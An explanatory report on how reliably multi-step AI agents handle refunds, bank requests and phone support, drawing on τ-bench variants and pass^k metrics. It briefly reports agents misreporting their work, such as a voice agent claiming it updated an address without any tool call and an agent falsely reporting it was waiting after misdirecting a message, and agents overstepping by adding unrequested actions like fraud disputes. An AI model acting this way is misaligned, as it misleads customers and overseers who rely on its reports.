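# Multi-step AI agents in retail, finance and healthcare: what they do reliably and where they fail

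## What a multi-step agent is and why its reliability is hard to judge

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, choosing and taking actions in other software. The model is usually a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, which can only produce text on its own. Companies have recently connected these models to order systems, bank accounts and patient records. Shops, banks and clinics now use them to issue refunds, handle account queries and renew prescriptions, which used to need a person at every step.

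A customer who asks an online shop's chatbot how to return a water bottle gets an explanation of the returns policy. The explanation may be wrong and waste the customer's afternoon, but it doesn't change the shop's records. An agent that receives the same message finds the order, checks it against the shop's rules and issues the refund, so a mistake can send money to the wrong place.

### How an agent carries out a return

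A language model cannot access a database directly. The software around it, known as the scaffold, gives it instructions, a record of the conversation and a list of tools. To use the shop's systems, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 1234". The scaffold runs the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another tool call or a message to the customer, and this repeats until the task ends or the agent hands the case to a person, which companies call escalation.

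*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop that has tools of this kind. A return in a shop like this one might run as follows.

1. The customer writes that a water bottle leaks and asks for the money back. The scaffold passes this message to the model along with the policy, the shop's written rules about what the agent may do and under which conditions.
2. The agent asks for a name and postcode and calls a tool that looks them up. The tool returns a customer account. This only reads information.
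3. The agent calls a second tool to fetch the order, and gets back the items, their prices, the delivery status and the payment method. This, too, only reads.
4. The agent compares the order with the policy. Has the parcel arrived? Has the customer already returned something from this order, which the shop allows only once? If the return is permitted, the agent describes it to the customer and waits for a yes.
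5. The agent calls the refund tool with an order number, the number of the item and a payment method. This changes state: the order's status is now different, and money will move.
6. The agent reads the tool's reply, which is either a confirmation or an error message.
7. The agent tells the customer what it has done.

Only the fifth step is a state-changing action, meaning a tool call that alters a record, moves money or commits someone to something. In the other steps, the agent reads, compares and talks. If it looks up the wrong order, it can notice the mistake and look up the right one without leaving anyone worse off. After the fifth step, it can no longer correct a mistake so harmlessly.

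### Why one wrong step can spoil the task

Suppose the customer has bought two water bottles in separate orders, and at step three the agent fetches the older one. The remaining steps may still go smoothly, because the older order is real, has arrived, and can be returned under the policy. The refund tool accepts the valid request, the reply confirms it, and the agent reports success. The customer has a refund for the wrong bottle even though the agent carried out six of the seven steps properly.

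Software can block some mistakes. In the shop that Yao and colleagues built, using a payment method that does not belong to the customer produces an error message. Other rules appear only in the written policy, so the model has to apply them. For example, the customer must agree to a return before it is made, but an agent that doesn't ask can still issue the refund.

Errors that the software doesn't catch tend to start early and go uncorrected. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

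One run they describe took place in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming and the misdirected message did the damage, and they were the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

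Such a mistake is hard to undo. Engineers can restore an earlier saved copy of an agent's memory, but the refund stays issued, and the restored agent may issue it again. Ordinary payment software guards against duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so that repeating the request has no effect. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the wording may differ slightly, in which case a key computed from the wording won't match the first one. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs.

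### Multiplying the steps

A simple model shows why long tasks are hard. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent, and if any error ruins the task, then the chance of completing *n* steps is

success = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes about 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. At 69 steps, it fails more often than it succeeds. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes about 36% of 20-step tasks. By the same calculation, a shop that wants 99% of its 20-step tasks done correctly needs an agent that makes no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

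These numbers are a useful warning, but they forecast success poorly because the model counts every error as fatal. A good agent that receives an error message will often correct its request and try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. The failed runs above suggest that agents repair errors less often than one would hope, but they are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Their annotator was an AI model, and the tasks were mostly research questions, with no customer present.

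Steps are not independent either. An agent that fetches the wrong order will probably get the next four steps wrong too, and an agent that can handle a simple return will probably get every step of it right. The number of steps, *n*, also varies. An agent in trouble keeps trying, so a task that needs 20 operations can take 80, and the length of a run is sometimes a result of failure rather than its cause.

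Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tested a version of this model against results from METR, a nonprofit that grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the data well. If so, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

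Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he reported that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. Its extra parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls during the task. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the agent in the example completes about 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, much better than a constant rate implies.

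The revision lowers the estimate of the agent's reliability on very short tasks. With a constant failure rate, the same agent would reach 99% success on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds, but with Hamilton's curve it reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. A third curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% point at tasks about twenty times longer, so Ord calls estimates at that level "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters because a shop or a pharmacy cares far more about the 99% point than about the 50% point.

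A mix of easy and nearly impossible tasks can make the failure rate fall as agents work, even if the agents don't grow more careful. The long tasks an agent completes will mostly be the kinds it finds easy, where its failure rate was low from the start. An average over both kinds doesn't show this, and neither do most published success rates.

### Two agents with the same score

Because an average success rate can hide inconsistency, researchers use three measures. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share it completes correctly on all *k* separate attempts. Pass@k is the share it completes correctly at least once in *k* attempts. As *k* grows, pass^k can only fall or stay level, while pass@k can only rise or stay level.

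To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. In the formulas below, C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the tester averages over all the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For instance, if an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, there are 70 possible sets of four attempts, and 15 of those sets contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or about 21%.

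Two agents can both score 80% on one attempt per task in different ways. Agent A might have an 80% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves 80 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 20.

| | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Agent B: always solves 80 in 100, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A's pass^4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Agent B's stays at 80% however often the tester repeats the tasks.

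Consistency matters to a shop even though no customer asks for the same refund four times, because thousands of customers ask for much the same refund. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests a day. Agent A gets about 200 wrong, scattered over every kind of request, so the shop can find them all only by checking all 1,000. Agent B also gets 200 wrong, but they are the same sorts of request each day, such as exchanges that involve a gift card. Once testing has revealed this pattern, the shop can send those 200 to its service staff and leave the other 800 to the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy alone cannot distinguish two such agents.

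The plan works only if the shop can recognise a hard request before the agent acts on it. If the 20 tasks Agent B cannot do look just like the others beforehand, its consistency is of little use. Agent A is better for some work. A programmer who has automatic tests can let it try four times and keep the version that passes, which is why pass@k is popular in coding. Refunds can't be handled this way because each attempt may move money.

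Real agents fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of those remaining tasks, its pass^1 would be 50% and its pass^4 about 35%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same pass^1 but a pass^4 of only 6%.

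### What the evidence can show

Most of what the public knows about agents in shops, banks and clinics comes from simulated tests, companies' own figures and official pilots.

In a simulated test, a second AI model, called the simulated user, plays the customer, and the agent works on an invented database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Testers can repeat the same task as often as they like, which pass^k requires, and can give rival models identical tasks. The drawback is that the tests are somewhat tidy. Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have exactly one right outcome, and they acknowledge that their check would pass a refund the customer never confirmed. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the grading covers the work as a whole instead of only what a program can check.

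It is also hard to confirm very high reliability with tests. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even with 300 tasks, an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Faulty tasks can make an agent look less reliable than it is, since a perfect agent would score only 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

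Company figures describe real work, often in large volumes. But the company decides what counts as success and which numbers to publish, and outsiders can seldom repeat the measurement. A shop that reports how many chats its agent "resolved" may be counting customers who gave up. The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents, as used within OpenAI, complete tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate ranged from 25% to 79% across types of task, so a company could change its overall average substantially just by giving its agents different tasks.

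In an official pilot, a public body lets a company try an agent on real cases under set conditions and usually requires reports. This gives the company less freedom to choose how to measure the agent's performance. However, pilots tend to be small and to start with easier cases. When a professional confirms each decision before it takes effect, the outcomes depend on both the agent and the professional, and only a record of the professional's corrections can show how the agent would have done alone.

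Scores from 2024 and 2025 also come from much weaker models than the present ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an article on METR's November update, Faisal (2026) reports that by late 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models everyday office tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and the best models earned about 65% of the available marks. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

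## Orders, returns and exchanges: the simulated shop desk

The usual test for customer-service agents is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells such agents to businesses. Tau stands for "tool-agent-user". It has two parts, a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

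Each of the 115 retail tasks has a set of instructions that gives the simulated customer a name, a request and a temperament, and a list of the database changes a perfect agent would make. The agent never sees either. GPT-4 plays the customer and reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent gets full credit if it leaves the database exactly as the listed changes would have and gives the customer any facts they needed, such as a total price. Otherwise it gets no credit.

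### A wrong address on two orders

Yao and colleagues print several conversations in which an agent running GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, failed. In one, the simulated customer is Mei Patel of 445 Maple Drive, Fort Worth, who is brief, polite and sometimes forgetful. Her instructions are to check whether she mistyped her address and correct it on her account and all her orders. Her child is too young for a jigsaw she ordered, so she must then exchange it for the easiest one in the shop.

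She first says that she may have entered the wrong address on a recent order. The agent asks for her email, which she has forgotten, so it finds her account by name and postcode. The account lists her address as 443 Maple Drive and shows two orders. The agent asks which order she means, and she remembers only that it included a jigsaw. The agent opens both. The first contains perfume, dumbbells, a luggage set and a garden hose, and totals $1,449. The second contains the jigsaw and four other items. Both are due to ship to 443 Maple Drive.

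The agent shows her the address on the jigsaw order and asks whether it is right. She gives the correct one and asks the agent to change "my user address and the order address". The agent repeats the new address and, after she confirms it, updates her account and the jigsaw order. Then it finds a 500-piece puzzle for beginners and, once she agrees, makes the swap and refunds the $7.98 difference, and she says that is all.

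The agent made three of the four required changes and scored zero. The dumbbells and the luggage will still go to the wrong house. Mei Patel would see no problem in the conversation, because the agent was courteous, asked permission before each change and reported accurately what it had done.

The agent had just read both orders, and both had the same wrong house number. A shop assistant who noticed that would probably have asked about it. In the agent's defence, the customer spoke of "the order address" and never mentioned a second order. But Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also forget things and don't know a shop's rules, and that the agent has to cope with this.

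The sequence of steps matters too. Under the shop's policy, changing the items in an order locks it. An agent that changed the jigsaw first could not then have corrected the address on that order.

### The first results

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested. It completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of completing a task correctly in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor or erratic on others.

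The researchers read 40 failed retail attempts. Four failed because the test's instructions to the customer contained a typo or an ambiguity. In 20 of the other 36, the agent got a detail wrong, either in a tool call or in what it told the customer. For example, one customer wanted a less bright desk lamp. The agent offered two lamps as suitable, but one was exactly as bright as the old lamp, and the customer chose it.

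In nine cases the agent made the wrong kind of decision because it misunderstood or overlooked a rule. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, but when a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, the agent exchanged the keyboard straight away and then couldn't exchange the thermostat. In the remaining seven cases it did only part of the job, as with Mei Patel.

The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is limited evidence that an agent can follow a policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, so it hadn't needed the rules for most of the tasks it completed. The airline's rules about baggage, fares and refunds can't be guessed, and removing them cut the score from 33% to 11%. The airline result is more relevant to a shop with unusual rules.

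### When the customer has to act too

The simulated customer in the shop only talks to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a phone company to the test because some problems also require the customer to act. A customer with no mobile data, for example, may have to turn off airplane mode, which the company cannot do remotely. The agent can look up an account or switch on roaming, while the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing the settings of a mock phone. The agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

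GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, completed 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the new telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues also gave the agent control of the customer's phone to see how much of the difficulty came from guiding the customer. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25. When they had to work with a customer, both models failed nearly every task that needed more than seven actions.

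Some of the simulated customers were given a personality. Agents tended to do worse with a retired librarian uneasy with technology than with an office administrator comfortable with it. But they did as badly or worse with customers given no personality, so it is unclear how much the librarian's unease mattered.

Models now have little trouble guiding a customer, at least in simulation. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same telecom tasks. Two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and the largest Qwen3.5, completed about 98% of them.

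### Retail scores in 2026 and the errors behind them

Sierra says leading models now "routinely break 80%" on a single attempt at the shop, airline and phone-company tasks. It has since added a harder test based on a bank's manual. On retail alone, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9%. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, at 87.1% in October 2026. Yano and colleagues measured 88.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 and 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

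The figures for Muse Glimmer, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol are pass^1 scores, averaged over three or four runs of each task. Muse Glimmer had four runs, so its pass^4 could be anywhere from 48%, if its failures were spread over as many tasks as possible, to 87%, if it failed the same tasks each time. These scores therefore don't show how far models have improved on GPT-4o's pass^8 score of 25%.

Retail scores have stuck between 80% and 92%, even though some of the same models complete 98% of the telecom tasks, which were once the hardest. One reason is probably that people wrote the retail and airline tasks by hand and made mistakes, whereas Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks with a program that checks that each one has a solution.

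The airline answer keys were especially bad. When Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton reused the airline tasks, they left out 24 of the original 50 because the keys were faulty. Amazon audited the tasks, and Anthropic and others contributed corrections. In March 2026, Sierra adopted many of these corrections in a new version, which it describes in *𝜏³-Bench* (2026). Published scores come from both older and newer versions, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

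The corrections also missed some errors. Yano and colleagues, who were translating the test into Japanese, found that about 10% of the retail and airline tasks were still invalid. One had the wrong price for a garden hose. Another required an exchange that the database made impossible. In others, the customer's instructions left out a necessary choice, such as which card to use, so even a perfect agent could match the expected answer only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 58% of the 12 faulty retail tasks and about 83% of the 80 that needed no changes.

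The simulated customers also make mistakes. Reviewers for Barres and colleagues read 50 retail conversations and found that the customer departed from its instructions or behaved unnaturally in 20. In six of these, the mistake made the task impossible. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the causes of GLM-5.2's 63 failures in 342 retail attempts on their Japanese version. It attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the answer check. If that is right, the agent was at fault in only about 7% of attempts, although it scored 82%. The English figure may differ, because the simulated customer followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

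Errors of this kind mostly make agents look worse than they are. A simulated customer can also make them look better, for instance by being more patient than a real one. Seshadri and colleagues (2026), cited by Yano and colleagues, concluded in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people and that the choice of simulator can change an agent's score substantially. An agent that scores 88% on the retail test could therefore fail more or fewer than 12 of every 100 requests in a real shop.

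Yano and colleagues also found that the test's scoring method can inflate the results of agents that break down often. When a model returns an empty reply or a tool call that the software cannot read, the scoring program treats this as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then drops the attempt from the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under the original method and 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted such breakdowns as failures. Its retail score fell from 85.3% to 50.9%.

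The largest models hardly ever break down like this, so the correction changes their scores by only a few points. GPT-5.6 Sol's retail score fell from 84.5% to 81.3%. But a shop that wanted a cheap agent might have picked the small model, since its original score was as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and some customers might then have received empty replies instead of refunds.

### The same tasks by telephone

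*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of these tasks into phone calls: 114 for the shop, 50 for the airline and 114 for the phone company. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words and a speech synthesiser speaks them. The agent listens and answers aloud, and both sides can talk at once. The database, tools and policies are the same as in the written test, so the scores are directly comparable.

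The researchers tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, waited their turn and phoned from a quiet room. In the realistic condition, they had varied accents and called from noisy places. The line dropped about 2% of the sound, and the voice was sometimes muffled. Callers also coughed, interrupted, said "mm-hmm" while the agent was speaking, and said "hold on" to someone else in the room.

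| | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Retail, clean | Retail, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI voice model | 49% | 35% | 71% | 45% |
| Google voice model | 31% | 26% | 45% | 30% |
| xAI voice model | 51% | 38% | 48% | 39% |

Using text, GPT-5 completed 85% of all tasks and 81% of the retail ones. The best voice model was 34 points behind in clean audio and 46 points behind in realistic audio (calculated before rounding).

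One of the calls concerns the same jigsaw order as Mei Patel's conversation. Google's agent interrupts the caller's first sentence with a greeting. A minute later it asks which request to deal with first. The caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first", and the agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds, until the caller speaks again. Soon after, the caller asks someone else to wait a moment, and the agent breaks off its own question to reply. None of this could happen in a written chat. Dealing with the jigsaw first is also risky, because swapping it locks the order before anyone has corrected the address.

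Identifying the customer causes the most trouble. In a written chat, the customer's name and email arrive as text, and the agent can copy them into a tool call. On the phone, the agent has to hear them correctly, and if it gets one letter wrong, the lookup fails and it can do nothing else. Ray and colleagues told the agents to ask callers to spell their names letter by letter, but the agents still got names wrong. This affects shops more than most businesses because so many of the requests they receive depend on names, addresses and order numbers.

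The researchers added the conditions to the clean retail calls one at a time to measure their effects. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other overlapping talk by seven, and noise by four. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points but Google's by only one, so a shop's choice of supplier could decide whether customers with certain accents get served. However, the accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues regard these results as indicative only. xAI's score rose by four points when callers interrupted, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance.

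Mishearing explains only part of the gap. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and judged that the agent had caused 77 of the failures. The calls involved tasks that models had completed in writing or that most of the voice models had completed in clean audio. Reasoning errors caused 29 of the 77 failures, and transcription errors caused 26. In one call, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call.

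Voice agents may do worse partly because they have so little time to reason. GPT-5 can reason for as long as it needs before it writes a reply, but a caller expects an answer within about a second. GPT-4.1, which replies without reasoning first, completed 54% of the tasks in writing, hardly more than the 51% that the best voice model completed in clean audio. This suggests that much of the gap between that voice model and GPT-5, which completed 85% in writing, came from the missing reasoning, and that the audio itself lowered scores more once callers had accents and background noise.

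Later results support this. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice score in the realistic condition rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of that rise came in about two months, when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast, a voice model that reasons before it answers. According to Claw Times, it scored 62.3% in retail, lower than its scores for the airline (66%) and the phone company (73.7%).

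Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also ran the 278 tasks and measured 52.1% for the same xAI model, rather than 67%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads with 52% Real‑World Success*. No other model in that run reached 40%. The best voice agent failed about a third of the calls in one run and nearly half in the other, even though the simulated callers were more patient than real ones and never forgot anything.

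Callers who don't speak English may fare worse still. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,500 test calls with five voice systems. Scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but scores were 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The agents interrupted Mandarin speakers more often than English speakers, and they failed to answer Korean speakers more often.

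## Bank support from a 700-document manual

At the simulated shop desk, the agent gets the whole policy and a list of every tool before the conversation starts. A bank has many more products and procedures, and its service staff look things up in a manual while the customer waits. An agent doing their work has to find the right rule as well as follow it.

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test called τ-Banking, which Sierra released in March 2026. It is set in an invented bank, Rho-Bank, whose manual has 698 short documents. Some describe accounts, credit cards and instalment plans, and others set out internal procedures, such as how to replace a lost card. The test has 97 tasks. On average, a task depends on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33. As in the shop, the agent gets credit only if it leaves the database exactly as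 it should be.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the manual, under names with random digits, such as "close_bank_account_7392", so the agent can't guess them. To close an account, it has to find the document that mentions this tool and then unlock the tool. Even if it understands the request, it can't close the account without finding that document.

The rules, which are in different documents, also affect one another. One simulated customer, Jordan Chen, has just set up a company and wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Rho-Bank refuses business accounts to anyone who has a closed account, so closing the savings account first would prevent Chen from opening the business account. To open a savings account, a customer needs an existing account that is at least 14 days old,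 and once the old checking account is closed, Chen's only remaining one is 12 days old. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts first, then move the money and close the old ones. The simulated customer is also instructed to object that closing first is "the logical order", so the agent has to explain why the order has to change.

### A lost wallet

In one conversation that Shi and colleagues print, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 plays both the agent and the customer, Liang Jinhai, who may have lost a wallet holding the debit cards for two checking accounts. The agent searches the manual and suggests freezing both cards. Liang agrees and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. Rho-Bank requires two matching details before an agent may act on an account, so the agent looks up the customer and logs the identity check. It unlocks the tools for listing and freezing cards, then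 freezes both debit cards. It also looks up Liang's credit cards, finds one, and asks whether that was in the wallet too. Liang had forgotten about it. The agent searches the manual again and orders a replacement.

Liang then reports that the wallet is definitely gone and asks for new debit cards. The agent can replace one card at once, but the other belongs to an entry-level account, whose holder must wait 48 hours after cancelling a card before ordering another. The agent reads the recent transactions on both accounts, lifts the freezes, cancels both cards and orders one new card, which it later activates.

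Shi and colleagues designed the task so that the customer first asks for a freeze on the cards, but the rules for these cards and the accounts' transaction history require the agent to cancel them. An agent that froze the cards and ended the conversation would fail, even if the customer was satisfied.

In another task, Yuki Nakamura asks to close a credit card because of its annual fee, and the agent should talk the customer out of it. The agent must first check for disputed transactions, replacement cards in the post and money owed. It finds a debt of $75 and, once the customer agrees, pays it from the customer's checking account. It must then check whether Nakamura has tried to close the card in the past year, ask for the reason and record it. For someone who has had the card for at least two years and dislikes the fee, the correct next step is to offer a year without it, and an agent that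 simply closes the card as asked gets no credit. Nakamura's instructions are to accept this offer but never to ask for it, since a real customer wouldn't know about it.

### The first results

The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with several ways of searching the manual. One search tool matched keywords, and two others matched documents by meaning. In another setup, the agent used ordinary command-line tools to search the manual as a folder of files. This worked best on average. The researchers also ran the tasks without search, giving the agent exactly the documents each task required.

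| | Searching files, pass^1 | Searching files, pass^4 | Right documents supplied, pass^1 | Right documents supplied, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 32.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 9.3% | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 10.3% | 33.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 4.1% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 13.4% |

GPT-5.2 had the best single-attempt score of any agent that had to search, completing 25.5% of tasks when it searched the files. With one of the tools that match by meaning, it scored slightly lower on a single attempt, at 24.7%, but completed 13 of the 97 tasks (13.4%) on all four attempts, compared with nine (9.3%) when it searched the files. Sierra's blog post about the test, *τ-knowledge*, gives 9.3% as GPT-5.2's score over four attempts, whereas Shi and colleagues give 13.4% as the highest.

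Unlike many of the shop's tasks, these can't be done with common sense alone. Without the manual, the models completed about 2% of them. When agents received the entire manual at once, the best score was about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching the manual.

The best model failed six tasks in ten even when it was given exactly the right documents. Besides finding the rules, the agent has to work out how they combine and then carry out every step. GPT-5.2 gained only seven points when it was given the documents. When it searched for them itself, it found about 46% of those it needed, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, but scored about as well.

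Having to search for documents hurts agents' performance more when the search tool is poor. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested cheaper models on the same tasks with a single basic search tool. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 53% of the tasks when given the right documents, but only 15% when it had to find them. All five models' completion rates were at least 13 percentage points lower when they had to search. A bad search tool could hurt a bank's results more than choosing a weaker model.

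The agents also differed greatly in speed. When searching files, GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.5 took three. A typical reply took about three minutes from GPT-5.2 and 21 seconds from Claude. These times depend partly on how busy each company's servers were, but GPT-5.2 also ran more than twice as many search commands. Claude cost more, at $4.36 per task against $2.15 for GPT-5.2.

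Reviewers found that the simulated customer made a mistake that could have made the task impossible in four of 194 conversations, compared with six of 50 in the retail test. The manual is tidier than many real ones because AI models wrote it from a single consistent database, which kept out accidental contradictions. But the researchers deliberately steered many conversations towards awkward cases, so the scores don't predict what share of ordinary requests an agent would handle at a lender such as Klarna.

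### From a quarter to a half

Sierra has since tested 11 newer models and variants. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Each model could search by keyword, by meaning or through the command line, as it chose, which gave it more options than the agents in the first study. These extra options probably explain little of the improvement, because Shi and colleagues found no significant gain in completed tasks from adding a second search tool.

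As of early December 2026, the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), xAI's Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The differences among them are too small to matter.

Part of the rise since March may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to version 1.0.1, which revised the tasks and corrected a scoring program that had incorrectly scored some conversations in which the agent ran into trouble and recovered. The new version is still hard. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 completed 24.8% of the tasks in this version, using keyword search and a medium amount of reasoning.

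The 51% may also understate what the best models can do, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and their successors may never have taken the banking test. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its overall index in September, just as those two models took first place. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August, when the test still counted towards it, so that model must have taken the test and scored below the test's three leaders.

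They were tested on its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 workflows in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. The agent works across several simulated business applications and has to work out how to use each one. It scores zero on a workflow if it does something it was supposed to avoid. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without such a violation in 41.6% of the workflows, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. The tasks are different, but these results suggest that the newest models still can't do this kind of work reliably.

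Artificial Analysis reports no score for repeated attempts. GPT-5.5's rate of completing a task in all four attempts (pass^4) was a little over half its single-attempt rate (pass^1). If the December leaders are about as consistent, they would complete roughly 28% of the banking tasks in all four attempts.

### Where the agents go wrong

Shi and colleagues had AI models explain the failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe cover slightly less than half of the failures. Each group's share is approximate because AI models wrote the explanations.

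Poor searches and hasty assumptions caused about 23% of the failures. In one task, the customer asked which account paid the highest bonus for referring a friend. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although other kinds of account have referral bonuses too. They could have asked the customer or searched more widely.

In about 14.5% of failures, the agent misjudged how products work together. One customer wanted the highest interest on savings and was willing to open other accounts to get it. Some documents advertised extra interest for savers who also held a particular credit card. Many agents stopped comparing too early and recommended that combination, although a different savings account paid more with its basic rate alone.

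Doing things in the wrong order accounted for about 5%. Rho-Bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute pending. When a customer asked to dispute a transaction and raise the limit, many agents handled the requests in the order they came.

In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted a customer's claim that it should have checked. In one task, the agent files a dispute, and the bank's system shows that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid out without checking whether this was true. A bank would worry about these failures more than their small share suggests, because a dishonest customer could make the same claim on purpose.

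Sierra also found that many models carry out the correct actions and then add others that seem helpful but that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The test detects this because the final database contains an entry that shouldn't be there, but Sierra doesn't report how often it happens. Shi and colleagues use a checklist of required actions as a secondary measure, and they acknowledge that it doesn't count extra actions.

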